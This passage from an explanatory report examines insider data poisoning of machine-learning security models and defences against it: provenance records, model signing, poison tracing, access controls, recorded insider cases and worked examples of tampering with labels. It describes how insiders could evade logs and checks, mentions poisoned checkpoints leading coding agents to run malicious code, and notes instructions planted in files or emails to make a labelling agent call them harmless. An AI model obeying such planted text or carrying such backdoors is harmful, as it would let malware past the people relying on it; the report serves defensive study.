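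Each later step has its own record, which includes the hash of the record before it.

| Step | What the record contains | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The source of each file, and a hash of the file with its label | Data engineer |
| Feature extraction | Hashes of the collection record, the feature code and the finished vectors | Feature developer |
| Training | Hashes of the extraction record, the training program, its settings and the finished model | Engineer who runs the training |

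Before a release, the approver works backwards from the model, recomputes every hash and verifies every signature. Whether this check reveals tampering depends on when the tampering happened and who signed afterwards.

| Change | Does the check fail? |
|---|---|
| A data engineer relabels 8 malicious files after signing the list | Yes, 8 hashes no longer match |
| Someone edits the stored feature vectors or swaps the finished model | Yes |
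| The data engineer relabels the 8 files before signing the list | No |
| The feature developer caps the number of sections at eight, then signs the new code and vectors | No, but the record names the developer and the code version |
| The developer adds the cap only to the code on customers' computers | Only if the record covers that copy |
| The data engineer relabels the 8 files and signs a new list, and colleagues repeat the later steps | No, unless someone kept the old list |

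A company can preserve old lists in a ledger, a log where users can add entries but cannot change or remove them.

Hashing takes few resources. If the 100,000 files average one megabyte and a computer hashes 500 megabytes a second, it can hash them all in about 200 seconds. The same computer can hash 50 million such files in about 28 hours. Storing old versions of the data takes more resources, but the company needs them because it cannot restore a deleted file from its hash.

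### Systems for recording provenance

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes VAMP, which adapts a system for authenticating photographs, video and audio to cover datasets, software and models. Each dataset, program and model has a manifest, a signed file containing the item's hashes and pointers to the manifests of its sources. A user can follow these pointers from a finished model back to the training data, the software and any earlier model that the team adapted.

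VAMP can hash a large dataset in chunks, so training software can verify the data as it arrives. This becomes laborious for neural networks, which train on small batches. If the team has not yet chosen a batch size, someone has to compute separate hashes for each size they might use.

VAMP also enters each manifest or its hash in a ledger, which preserves the order of the entries. A signature alone does not reliably show when someone signed, because a dishonest signer can set their computer's clock to any date. Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft built VAMP as a web service. Their paper describes its design but does not report tests against attackers.

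Model signing is further along in practice. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The format lists the hash of every file in a model package and adds one signature for the whole list. Signers can use their company's existing keys or Sigstore, a free service that saves them from managing keys.

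NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future*, an interview from July 2026, project leader Mihai Maruseac said that the upload software of Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, also creates these signatures. The signing software is free, but Sigstore still labelled it an alpha release in October 2025 (*model-signing 1.1.1*).

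A model signature shows that the files are the ones the publisher signed, but not what data the model learned from. As of July 2026, OpenSSF still only planned to sign datasets separately and to combine all signed claims about a model, such as its test results, in one file. In one proposal, each claim would take up one line, but Maruseac pointed out that somebody could delete a line. An insider could hide a failed test this way.

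A machine-learning bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as datasets, earlier models and software libraries. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Sharif states that the two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, describe a model's origins without verifying them cryptographically. The list may be wrong or incomplete even if a company signs it. Maruseac hopes to generate these lists automatically from signed records instead of piecing them together from spreadsheets.

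### Proofs of training data

A signed training record contains the engineer's claim that a certain dataset produced the model. If the engineer had used different data, the recorded hashes would not reveal it, because the named dataset and the model would both still match them. A proof of training data would let someone else verify the claim.

The simplest proof is to repeat the training with the same data, code and random numbers, then compare the hashes of the two models. This is practical for a small decision tree, but it takes a lot of computation for a large neural network. The hashes of large networks may also differ even if the training is repeated faithfully, because parallel computing can introduce small rounding differences.

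Another method takes less computing. The engineer saves copies of the model during training, and the verifier repeats a few randomly chosen stretches and checks that each produces a model close to the next saved copy. If the engineer cheated in one stretch out of 100, repeating ten gives a 10% chance of finding that one. Researchers have also designed cryptographic proofs that an outsider can verify without seeing the data, but these have so far required much more computing than the training itself.

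| Tool | What it can establish | Maturity | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAMP | Which data, software and earlier models the signers declared | Research system from 2021 | Manifests for every object, and a ledger |
| Model signing | That the model files are the ones the publisher signed | In use, with dataset signing still planned in July 2026 | Managing keys and verifying signatures |
| Bill of materials | Which ingredients someone listed | Established formats, often compiled by hand | Keeping the list accurate |
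| Proof of training data | That the declared data produced the model | Research | Repeating some or all of the training |

Even a perfect proof would only confirm which data the model learned from, including any poison.

### Official guidance from 2025

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance with CISA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends that organisations:

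- log where data came from and its path through the system
- keep this log in a signed database that accepts only additions
- use hashes to check data in storage and after each transfer
- sign the original data, and have anyone who changes it sign the new version
- save every lasting change as a new entry
- verify the database's certificate before each training run, and stop the run if the check fails

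After a failed check, the organisation should audit the whole database. The agencies want companies to protect data against insiders from the moment it arrives. They also acknowledge that provenance information attached to content cannot show whether the content is true.

Their advice on telling poisoning from ordinary change is weaker. They write that slow change is more likely to be natural and abrupt change more likely to be an attack. But boiling-frog attacks are slow by design, and an attack that teaches the model to tolerate only a narrow range of activity may not noticeably change its overall performance.

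The guidance also covers models that a company obtains from others. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues discussed in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run malicious code. A company that starts from someone else's checkpoint therefore needs to include it in the provenance record, along with its own data.

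### Training with and without each source

Provenance can also help a company find poisoned data before release. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that groups training data by source, such as a device or user account. The method trains one model on all the untrusted data and another without one source's data, then compares the two on a trusted set. If the model without that source is more accurate, the method discards the source's data. It then repeats the test for the next source. Because it tests all of a source's data together, it needs far fewer rounds of training than RONI, which tests examples one at a time.

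The researchers simulated devices that supplied data to a simple two-class model. Compromised devices sent only poisoned records, with wrong labels and altered features. The table shows the model's average accuracy when each device supplied 50 records. It uses a version of RONI that RONI's designers had improved.

| Compromised devices | No defence | RONI | Grouping by source | All poison removed |
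|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

Grouping helped most when poisoning had left the undefended model no more accurate than chance. With only 10% of devices compromised, grouping did worse than no defence, presumably because it discarded clean data. The high figure at 50% may not be reliable, since in a similar test with 100 records per device, grouping stopped helping once half the devices were compromised.

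The method also needs enough trusted data. In a test with 1,000 training records, 200 of them poisoned, it needed at least 120 trusted records to do better than no defence. With 280, it removed nearly all the poison.

For companies without trusted data, Baracaldo and colleagues propose holding back half of each source's records for evaluation. When they test a source, they remove its records from both the training data and the evaluation data. In a small simulation, removing the poison only from the training data seemed to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the evaluation data contained the same poison. When they also removed it from the evaluation data, accuracy rose to 93%.

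These attackers wanted to ruin the model. A hidden tolerance for certain malware is harder to find. Suppose one account added the 100 harmless files that made the toy company's decision tree let through malware in the rare leaf. Removing that account's files makes the tree catch the malware again but raises overall accuracy by only 0.015 percentage points, and removing an honest account's files could easily change accuracy that much. Detection rates for each malware family would show the change more clearly.

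If the insider spreads the 100 files over ten accounts, removing one account leaves 90 files in place. The leaf then scores 17%, and the malware still passes. Baracaldo and colleagues assume that sources act independently and leave collusion to future work. They also assume that nobody can falsify the provenance records, but an insider might be able to.

### Tracing a mistake to its cause

A company may not discover that its model has learned to tolerate malicious activity until an attacker has taken advantage of it. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for neural networks that starts from one misclassified input and searches for the training examples responsible.

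They first calculate how forgetting each training example would change the model's parameters, and use the results to divide the examples into two clusters. They then adjust the model to make it forget one cluster. If F is the original model, F⁻ the adjusted one, x the misclassified input and y the wrong answer, they treat the forgotten cluster as innocent when

loss of F⁻ on (x, y) ≤ loss of F on (x, y)

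A low loss means the model is confident in the wrong answer. If it stays just as confident without the cluster, the cluster did not cause the mistake. In one image test, the loss was 0.09 for the original model, 0.02 after unlearning an innocent cluster and 6.91 after unlearning a poisoned one. The researchers set innocent clusters aside and divide the remaining examples again until they cannot rule out any more clusters.

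They tested the method on the EMBER malware data with a 128-feature version of Severi and colleagues' trigger. On average, 99.2% of the examples it identified were poisoned, and it found 98.2% of all the poison. The search took about 58 minutes on one machine. When the team used spectral signatures for the same task, only 2.1% of the identified examples were poisoned.

The method can also help determine whether poisoning caused the mistake, which is the first question in an investigation. If forgetting either of the first two clusters weakens the wrong answer, the researchers conclude that something other than poisoning, such as evasion, caused the mistake. In their tests, the method never misclassified evasion or an ordinary error as poisoning.

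Attackers who tried to avoid tracing usually weakened their own attacks. In a face-recognition test, making the poison resemble clean data cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28%. Even then, about 96% of the examples that tracing flagged were poisoned. The researchers did not test these countermeasures with the malware trigger.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to trace poison when many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. It also reports that Shan and colleagues' method performs less well on unbalanced data, so poison may be harder to trace in datasets with few malicious examples, such as Drebin, than in EMBER.

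After tracing an attack to the poisoned examples, the company still needs provenance records to connect them to an account, a supplier or a compromised server. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker might craft a misclassification that leads investigators to an innocent supplier, so they want a person to confirm the result before anyone acts on it. They also assume that the attacker has no access to the rest of the training pipeline, which is often untrue of an insider.

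### Rolling back and retraining

Suppose a company releases a new malware detector every month and traces a missed file to 100 training examples that one account added in March. Its training records show that the March and April releases used these examples but the February release did not. The company can restore the February detector the same day, although that version will miss some newer malware, and then retrain without the suspect data.

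Removing only the examples that tracing identifies could leave some poison behind. If an attacker added 6,000 files and the search finds 98.2% of them, 108 remain. In one test on face images, Shan and colleagues found that the missed examples had contributed little to the attack. Still, it is safer to exclude everything from the same source until someone has reviewed it, which the company can do only if it recorded the source.

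The same data may have gone into other models. In the OpenSSF interview, Maruseac describes feeding signed records into GUAC, a tool that maps how software components depend on each other. If someone marked a dataset as bad, GUAC would list every model in service that depended on it. This would require linked records for every dataset and model, which he presents as an ideal that may be years away. Google (2025) also expects that tamper-proof records could automate much of the work after an attack.

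### When an authorised insider signs the poison

The main objection to provenance as a defence is that a signature shows who supplied or approved the data but not whether the data is safe. A data engineer who adds the 100 harmless files can sign them with a valid key. The files are genuine and their labels are correct, so every check passes. A feature developer can also sign a harmful cap. Provenance therefore has to be combined with data screens and feature audits.

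For data from public feeds, the signature may not even identify the supplier. If the toy company signs files when it downloads them, the signature shows that they have not changed since, but it does not identify the attacker who uploaded them.

A signed record may still make an attack riskier for the insider. Shan and colleagues argue that a defence has to stop every attack, while a single successful investigation is enough for the attacker to face consequences. This should matter more to an employee with a job to lose than to an anonymous outsider, but they did not measure deterrence. The risk of being caught is a weaker deterrent if the insider expects nobody to notice the tolerance or is using a colleague's stolen account.

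The claim that provenance records speed up investigation and recovery is stronger than the claim that they deter insiders, because it doesn't depend on the attacker's fear of being caught. A company that knows who added each file can start with one account's 100 files instead of all 100,000. But the record cannot establish intent, because an engineer who collected those files for an honest reason would have left the same entries.

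### When the insider runs the logging system

All of this depends on the records being genuine. Stokes and colleagues name insiders as a threat to training data, but in the preprint of their paper they assume that VAMP's own service, database and ledger are secure. An insider who runs the logging system and controls its signing keys can replace an old list, change the dates and recompute every later hash. The false history then passes every check because each hash and signature matches.

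Storing a log's hashes outside the company can reveal that an insider has rewritten the log. If each log entry contains the hash of the previous one, the hash of entry 1,000 depends on all the entries before it. Suppose the company sends the latest hash to an outside auditor every evening, and one evening that is the hash of entry 1,000. If an insider later rewrites entry 500, the recomputed hash of entry 1,000 will not match the auditor's copy. The auditor does not need the data, but the check works only if someone compares the hashes and the insider cannot alter the auditor's copy.

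The outside copy protects only what is already in the log. If the insider enters a false source from the start, the auditor receives the hash of a false entry, and if the insider turns off logging before making a change, there may be no entry. To find such gaps, the company needs a separate record that someone else controls, such as the storage system's list of who opened and changed each file.

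## Access control, separation of duties and recorded insider cases

Provenance records show who used an access right and when. Access control determines who has that right, and separation of duties divides rights so that no one person can both make a change and approve it. Courts and journalists have documented a few cases of insiders damaging machine-learning projects. None involved a security model, but they give some idea of which rights insiders use and how companies notice the damage.

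### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern named Keyu Tian in August 2024. That October it confirmed the dismissal and said the intern had "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company then sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. It alleged that he had tampered with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. It also said its official projects were unaffected.

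The court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's larger claim and its demand for an apology, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

Tian admits using a program, written with GPT's help, to stop or stall another intern's training jobs. He says he did this about five times in ten days because the other intern had been stopping other people's jobs. Stopping a job requires access to shared machines but none of the six pipeline rights.

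Former colleagues, three of them under their own names, describe something much more serious. They allege that the sabotage lasted from March to 30 July 2024 and affected two projects, one generating images and the other video. Their account involves two kinds of access:

- Editing stored data. The image project relied on text features that the team had computed in advance and kept on shared storage, according to 虎嗅's *双面田柯宇* (2026). The colleagues say that someone altered the shared copy of the model that produces such features, and that training recovered once the project's author downloaded a fresh copy.
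- Changing code. On 30 July the team found alterations in the software that passes training examples to the model. According to 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026), the colleagues say that scripts used administrator rights to replace files, then restored the files' dates and permissions.

Both articles stress that these are one side's allegations. If the account is accurate, the login record exposed the culprit by showing that only Tian and the machine's owner had logged in to the affected machine. The restored file dates would have misled an investigator. Checking a hash of the shared model before each training run could have revealed the altered copy in March.

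The colleagues also say that Tian attended the meetings where the team tried to find the fault. The failures were intermittent, so the team could not easily tell whether the cause was hardware, data or code. By this account, engineers took more than four months to find sabotage that repeatedly made training fail. A hidden tolerance does not make training fail, so engineers would not have that reason to investigate.

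### The Beijing deletion case

IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes a Beijing criminal case that has ended with a final judgment. A company moved one department's data from an old group of servers to a new one and told the staff they no longer had permission to use the old group. All of them acknowledged the message, but their accounts still worked on the old servers.

On 3 September 2024, an engineer in that department, named only as Wang, logged in to the old servers and found that the department's folder was gone. He then opened another department's folder, entered a command to delete everything in it and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before the operations staff traced it to his computer and stopped it. It affected about 89 terabytes, including models for generating 3D objects and the data used to train them. The court sentenced Wang to five years and ten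 months in prison, and a higher court dismissed his appeal on 26 June 2026.

The company had sent a message withdrawing Wang's right to edit or delete, but had not removed that right in its systems, and Wang used it. The operations staff noticed because the training system stopped working. By contrast, deleting the 16 malicious files would make the toy company's decision tree tolerant without disrupting anything, and the command would finish almost immediately.

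### Attempts by outsiders

In other cases where security models were the targets, the people responsible or accused worked outside the companies that ran the models. In 2015, two former employees of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab alleged that it had spent years tricking rivals' products into classifying harmless files as malicious. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals* names Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the alleged targets.

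Kaspersky said it had "never conducted any secret campaign" of this kind, according to TechCentral.ie's *Kaspersky denies faking anti-virus info to thwart rivals* (2015). The head of its competitor Dr.Web told Krebs on Security (2015) that both companies had experimented with ways to expose vendors who blindly accepted malware information from rivals. Exposing careless copying is different from trying to cause damage, and the public evidence does not show which account of Kaspersky's conduct is right.

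The alleged method in effect used the rights to add and label data from outside the company, because a company that copies its competitors' verdicts lets them label its files. The alleged aim was to cause false alarms rather than to make the model tolerate malicious files. But a company that copies malicious verdicts without checking them may copy benign ones just as readily.

Gmail users have a small amount of control over how messages are labeled, since they can report that a message is not spam. Spammers have tried to use this to make Gmail's filter tolerate spam. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts to skew the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018 by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as harmless.

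MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case of data poisoning through VirusTotal, where an attacker needs only permission to upload files. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of uploads from one ransomware family. Someone had used a program to produce many variants of a single file. Some variants no longer ran, but antivirus products still assigned them to the family. A detector trained on them could learn to treat broken files as ransomware, although the case does not show that this happened to any product.

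### No confirmed case of an insider's tolerance

There is no publicly confirmed case of an insider tampering with a deployed security model so that it lets malicious activity through. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) lists insiders among those who could plausibly poison training data and argues that poisoning is no longer hypothetical. But none of the study's four main examples involves an insider at a company that runs a security model. They are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, manipulation of Wikipedia and a web image collection, a network of pro-Russian websites, and a research study on doses of the drug warfarin.

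Surveys measure concern about poisoning better than they measure how often it happens. In 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning: Industry Perspectives*. When asked which attack would affect them most, the organisations named poisoning more often than any other, and 25 of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Their answers do not show how many of them had had their systems poisoned.

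The lack of public cases is weak evidence that such tampering does not happen. A study of insider fraud by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (CMU/SEI, 2012) found that most incidents came to light through audits, customer complaints or suspicious co-workers. Customers have little to complain about when an insider has made a detector tolerate certain malware, because the detector raises no alert. If a customer does find the malware, the company may attribute the miss to ordinary error.

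Poisoning cases are also likely to be few because an insider who wants to get one file past a detector can often do so more easily by adding it to an exception list or closing the alert. Poisoning makes more sense for someone who wants the detector to keep passing new malware after those options are gone.

### A control for each right

Companies can restrict each of the six rights, though every restriction leaves a gap.

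| Right | Main controls | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Access only to what a job requires; trusted test set off limits to builders | People remember what they have read |
| Add | A limit on each contributor's share, and a waiting period before training | One person may control several accounts |
| Label | Random assignment of files, and a second opinion on benign labels | Two labellers may collude or make the same mistake |
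| Edit or delete | Temporary access for an approved task, with old versions kept | Tampering before the company saves the first version |
| Change feature code | Approval by a second developer, who sees which feature values change | A harmful change with a plausible reason |
| Approve a release | An approver who cannot change data or code, and an independent test | A stolen approver account |

Under the principle of least privilege, each account has only the rights its user needs. A labeller at the toy company has to open files and record verdicts, but does not need to read the feature code or see which files are rare. Withholding that access also makes it harder for a labeller to work out which wrong labels would do the most damage.

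Temporary access gives someone a permission for a limited time. For example, a data engineer might need to remove duplicate files. After a colleague approves the task, the system lets the engineer delete files from one folder for two hours. The permission then expires automatically, so nobody has to remember to withdraw it. An expiry date on Wang's account would have enforced the rule that his company had only announced.

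How well approval works depends on what the approver can see. If the engineer asks to delete 316 files, of which 300 are duplicates and 16 are malicious files from the rare leaf, the total looks reasonable. The approver is much more likely to notice the 16 if they can see the number of deletions for each malware family and whether another copy of each file remains.

Limiting each contributor's share of the training data works most directly in anomaly detectors, where an attacker's share caps how far they can move the baseline. In a classifier, a limit on each contributor's share of the total does little to stop an insider from making the model tolerate a narrow group of files. The 100 harmless files that made the toy company's decision tree tolerant are only 0.1% of its training data, so a limit of 5% per contributor would not block them. The company has to limit each contributor's share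 within small groups of similar files.

Waiting before training on new data, as with the 30-day wait for benign labels in EMBER2024, leaves time for other evidence to expose a wrong label. It does not help against clean-label poisoning, where the labels are correct.

A team other than the data engineers should hold an append-only copy of the logs that the engineers cannot access, and someone on that team has to read it. At a minimum, they can compare the actual deletions with the list of approved tasks.

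Even without read access to the trusted test set, an insider who can submit unlimited trial models and see detailed results can adjust a poisoned model until its results look normal. The company can limit the number of trials per release and tell builders only whether a model passed or failed, while the approver sees the detection rate for each malware family.

### One analyst and thirty alerts

Analysts can label training data through their verdicts on alerts. They may also be able to write suppression rules, which automatically close future alerts of a certain kind, so one rule can produce many labels.

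Suppose the toy company has ten analysts who receive 2,000 alerts a month, and every alert closed as a false alarm adds a file to the training set with a benign label. One analyst wants the detector to pass malware that has more than eight sections and fewer than ten imports, which is a rare combination. The analyst writes a rule that closes all alerts about such files as false alarms, and explains that a customer's installer keeps setting off the detector. In the next month the rule closes 30 alerts, all about malware, and nobody looks at the files.

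The rare leaf held 20 malicious and 5 benign files before the rule. After retraining, it holds 20 malicious and 35 benign files, so its score falls from 80% to 36% and the detector passes every file in it. Deleting the rule before retraining would have brought back the alerts it hid, but deleting it afterward does not, because the detector has been trained on the false labels.

The table compares what happens with each control on its own.

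| Control | Files in the leaf after a month | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 malicious, 35 benign | 36% | The malware passes |
| A second analyst checks each closed alert and corrects nine in ten | 47 malicious, 8 benign | 85% | The detector still flags the malware |
| No analyst may supply more than a fifth of the new labels in a leaf | 44 malicious, 11 benign | 80% | The detector still flags the malware |
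| Independent test before release | 20 malicious, 35 benign | 36% | The new model is tolerant, but the test can stop its release |

The second analyst corrects 27 of the 30 labels. The corrections, which involve similar files, can also all be traced to one rule and its author.

Under the share limit, the company counts every label that a rule creates as coming from the rule's author. The author can therefore supply only six of the 30 labels, so the other 24 alerts go to colleagues, who label the files as malicious. A limit on each analyst's share of all verdicts would have missed the attack, since 30 labels are only 1.5% of the monthly total and an average analyst supplies 10%. The one-fifth limit is hard to apply to very small groups of files, because a fifth of four new files is less than one.

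The independent test does not protect the training data, but it can detect the tampering because the trusted test set contains about 20 malicious files of the same kind, and the new model misses all of them. The approver has to check the results for this group separately, because overall accuracy barely changes. If the malware were so new that the test set had nothing like it, the test would not detect the tampering.

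A simpler solution is for the company never to turn an alert closed by a rule into a training label. The leaf then keeps its score of 80%, and the analyst would have to close alerts one at a time. Closing sixteen would be enough if nobody else labelled any files in the leaf, so assigning alerts at random also helps. With ten analysts, each would receive about three of the 30.

### Collusion and stolen accounts

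If the second analyst is an accomplice and approves all 30 labels, the score is 36% again. The share limit is harder to defeat. Three colluding analysts can supply 18 false labels, which leaves the score at 58%, and four can supply 24, which lowers it to 47%. The independent test still blocks the release unless the group also includes the release approver or someone who can change the test set.

Approval systems identify people by their accounts, so an analyst who has taken over a colleague's account can request a change and approve it without an accomplice. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes how IBM security testers hired to attack a client's systems used a data scientist's stolen login to reach the system that tracked the client's models.

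A company can make a stolen approver account harder to misuse by requiring a physical security key for every approval. It can also notify the approver through a separate channel and wait a day before the change takes effect, which gives the account's real owner time to object. The release software should refuse any model that fails the independent test, so that a stolen account cannot be used to override the result. Exceptions would need a second approver from another team.

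### Standards and the EU AI Act

Most published rules on this subject are voluntary. The NIST taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, last revised in March 2025, describes poisoning attacks and possible mitigations, such as cleaning the training data, without requiring any of them. MITRE ATLAS lists poisoned training data as an attack technique, and its recommended mitigations include controlling access to stored models and data, cleaning training data and recording where datasets came from.

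The European standards body ETSI published EN 304 223 as a European standard in January 2026. Under the standard, developers are to set up dedicated development environments, with technical controls that enforce separation and least privilege. ETSI also recommends independent security testers and asks operators to analyse logs for unexpected behaviour that might come from poisoning. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

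Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires them to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour, which does not obviously cover an employee using their own login. But it also calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of training data, whoever carries it out. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later training, a problem similar to that of alerts becoming labels.

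Many security models probably fall outside Article 15. The Act classes safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from that category. A tool that monitors employees is more likely to be covered, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour.

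Under the Act, Article 15 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for the uses on that list and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

These documents give a company reasons to restrict access, but they leave out the important details, such as how many people should approve a benign label or how large a share of the data one contributor may supply.

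### What the controls cost

Holding new files before training slows the response to new malware. If the toy company retrains once a month and holds every new file for 30 days, almost two months can pass before a new malware family enters the training data. Until then, the company can block known files by their hashes, but not altered copies.

A sensible compromise is to use malicious labels quickly and delay benign ones, since an attacker who adds files needs benign labels to train the model to tolerate malware. But this makes it easier to cause false alarms, which former Kaspersky employees accused Kaspersky of doing to its rivals' products. The company training the model could fast-track malicious labels only when two independent sources agree on them.

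If 1,700 of the 2,000 monthly alerts end as false alarms and a second person takes five minutes to check each one, checking them all takes about 142 hours a month, close to a full-time job. Checking a random tenth takes 14 hours and has a 96% chance of including at least one of the analyst's 30 false labels. But a single wrong label looks like an honest mistake, and the other false labels would still enter the training data unless the reviewer looked further. Reviewing suppression rules takes less time, because one check covers every alert that a rule will close.

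Busy reviewers may also approve changes without examining them. If the second analyst in the example examines only one file in five, they correct six labels. The leaf then holds 26 malicious and 29 benign files, its score is 47%, and the malware passes even though two analysts signed off on every label. The company can measure this problem by adding deliberately wrong labels to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. It must remove these test labels before training.

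Small teams cannot give each access right to a different person. With three people, one can collect and label files, another can write the feature code, and the third can hold the test set and approve releases. They can also review each other's work, but illness or a holiday will leave someone with two roles. A team of two could ask another department or an outside company to keep the logs and run the final test. If one engineer does everything, duties cannot be separated, and an outside copy of the data and logs is mainly useful for investigating afterwards.

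If a small company can adopt only one of these measures, the independent test is probably best. When its features are computed separately, the test can expose a tolerance in the model whether the cause is a false label, deleted data or a change in the feature code, while approval of labels covers only the first. The other controls still matter because the test can miss triggers and new kinds of malware.

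### AI agents as account holders

A company can restrict an AI agent's pipeline rights just as it restricts a person's. The agent should have its own account. If it works through an engineer's login, the log will not show which of them made a change, and the agent will have all of the engineer's rights.

Agents also add a new way to misuse the right to label. An attacker can put instructions in a file or an email for the agent to treat it as harmless. Anyone who can edit the agent's standing instructions can influence every verdict it gives, even without permission to label files. The company should therefore require a second person to approve changes to those standing instructions, as with changes to feature code.

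Two copies of the same agent are a poor substitute for two reviewers. If two people each miss one wrong label in ten and their mistakes are independent, one wrong label in 100 gets past both. Two copies of one model may fail on the same files, so one in ten could still get past both. A different model would probably make more independent mistakes, though the same misleading text might cause errors in both.

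An analyst who closes one alert every five minutes needs 80 minutes to create 16 false labels, while an agent might create thousands before anyone looks at the queue. Capping the agent's share of the labels in each group of similar files would limit the damage but leave more work to people. If the agent labels 90% of all alerts, a cap of one fifth per account would rule out most of its work. The company would then have to allow the agent a larger share and have people check a random sample of its benign labels before training.
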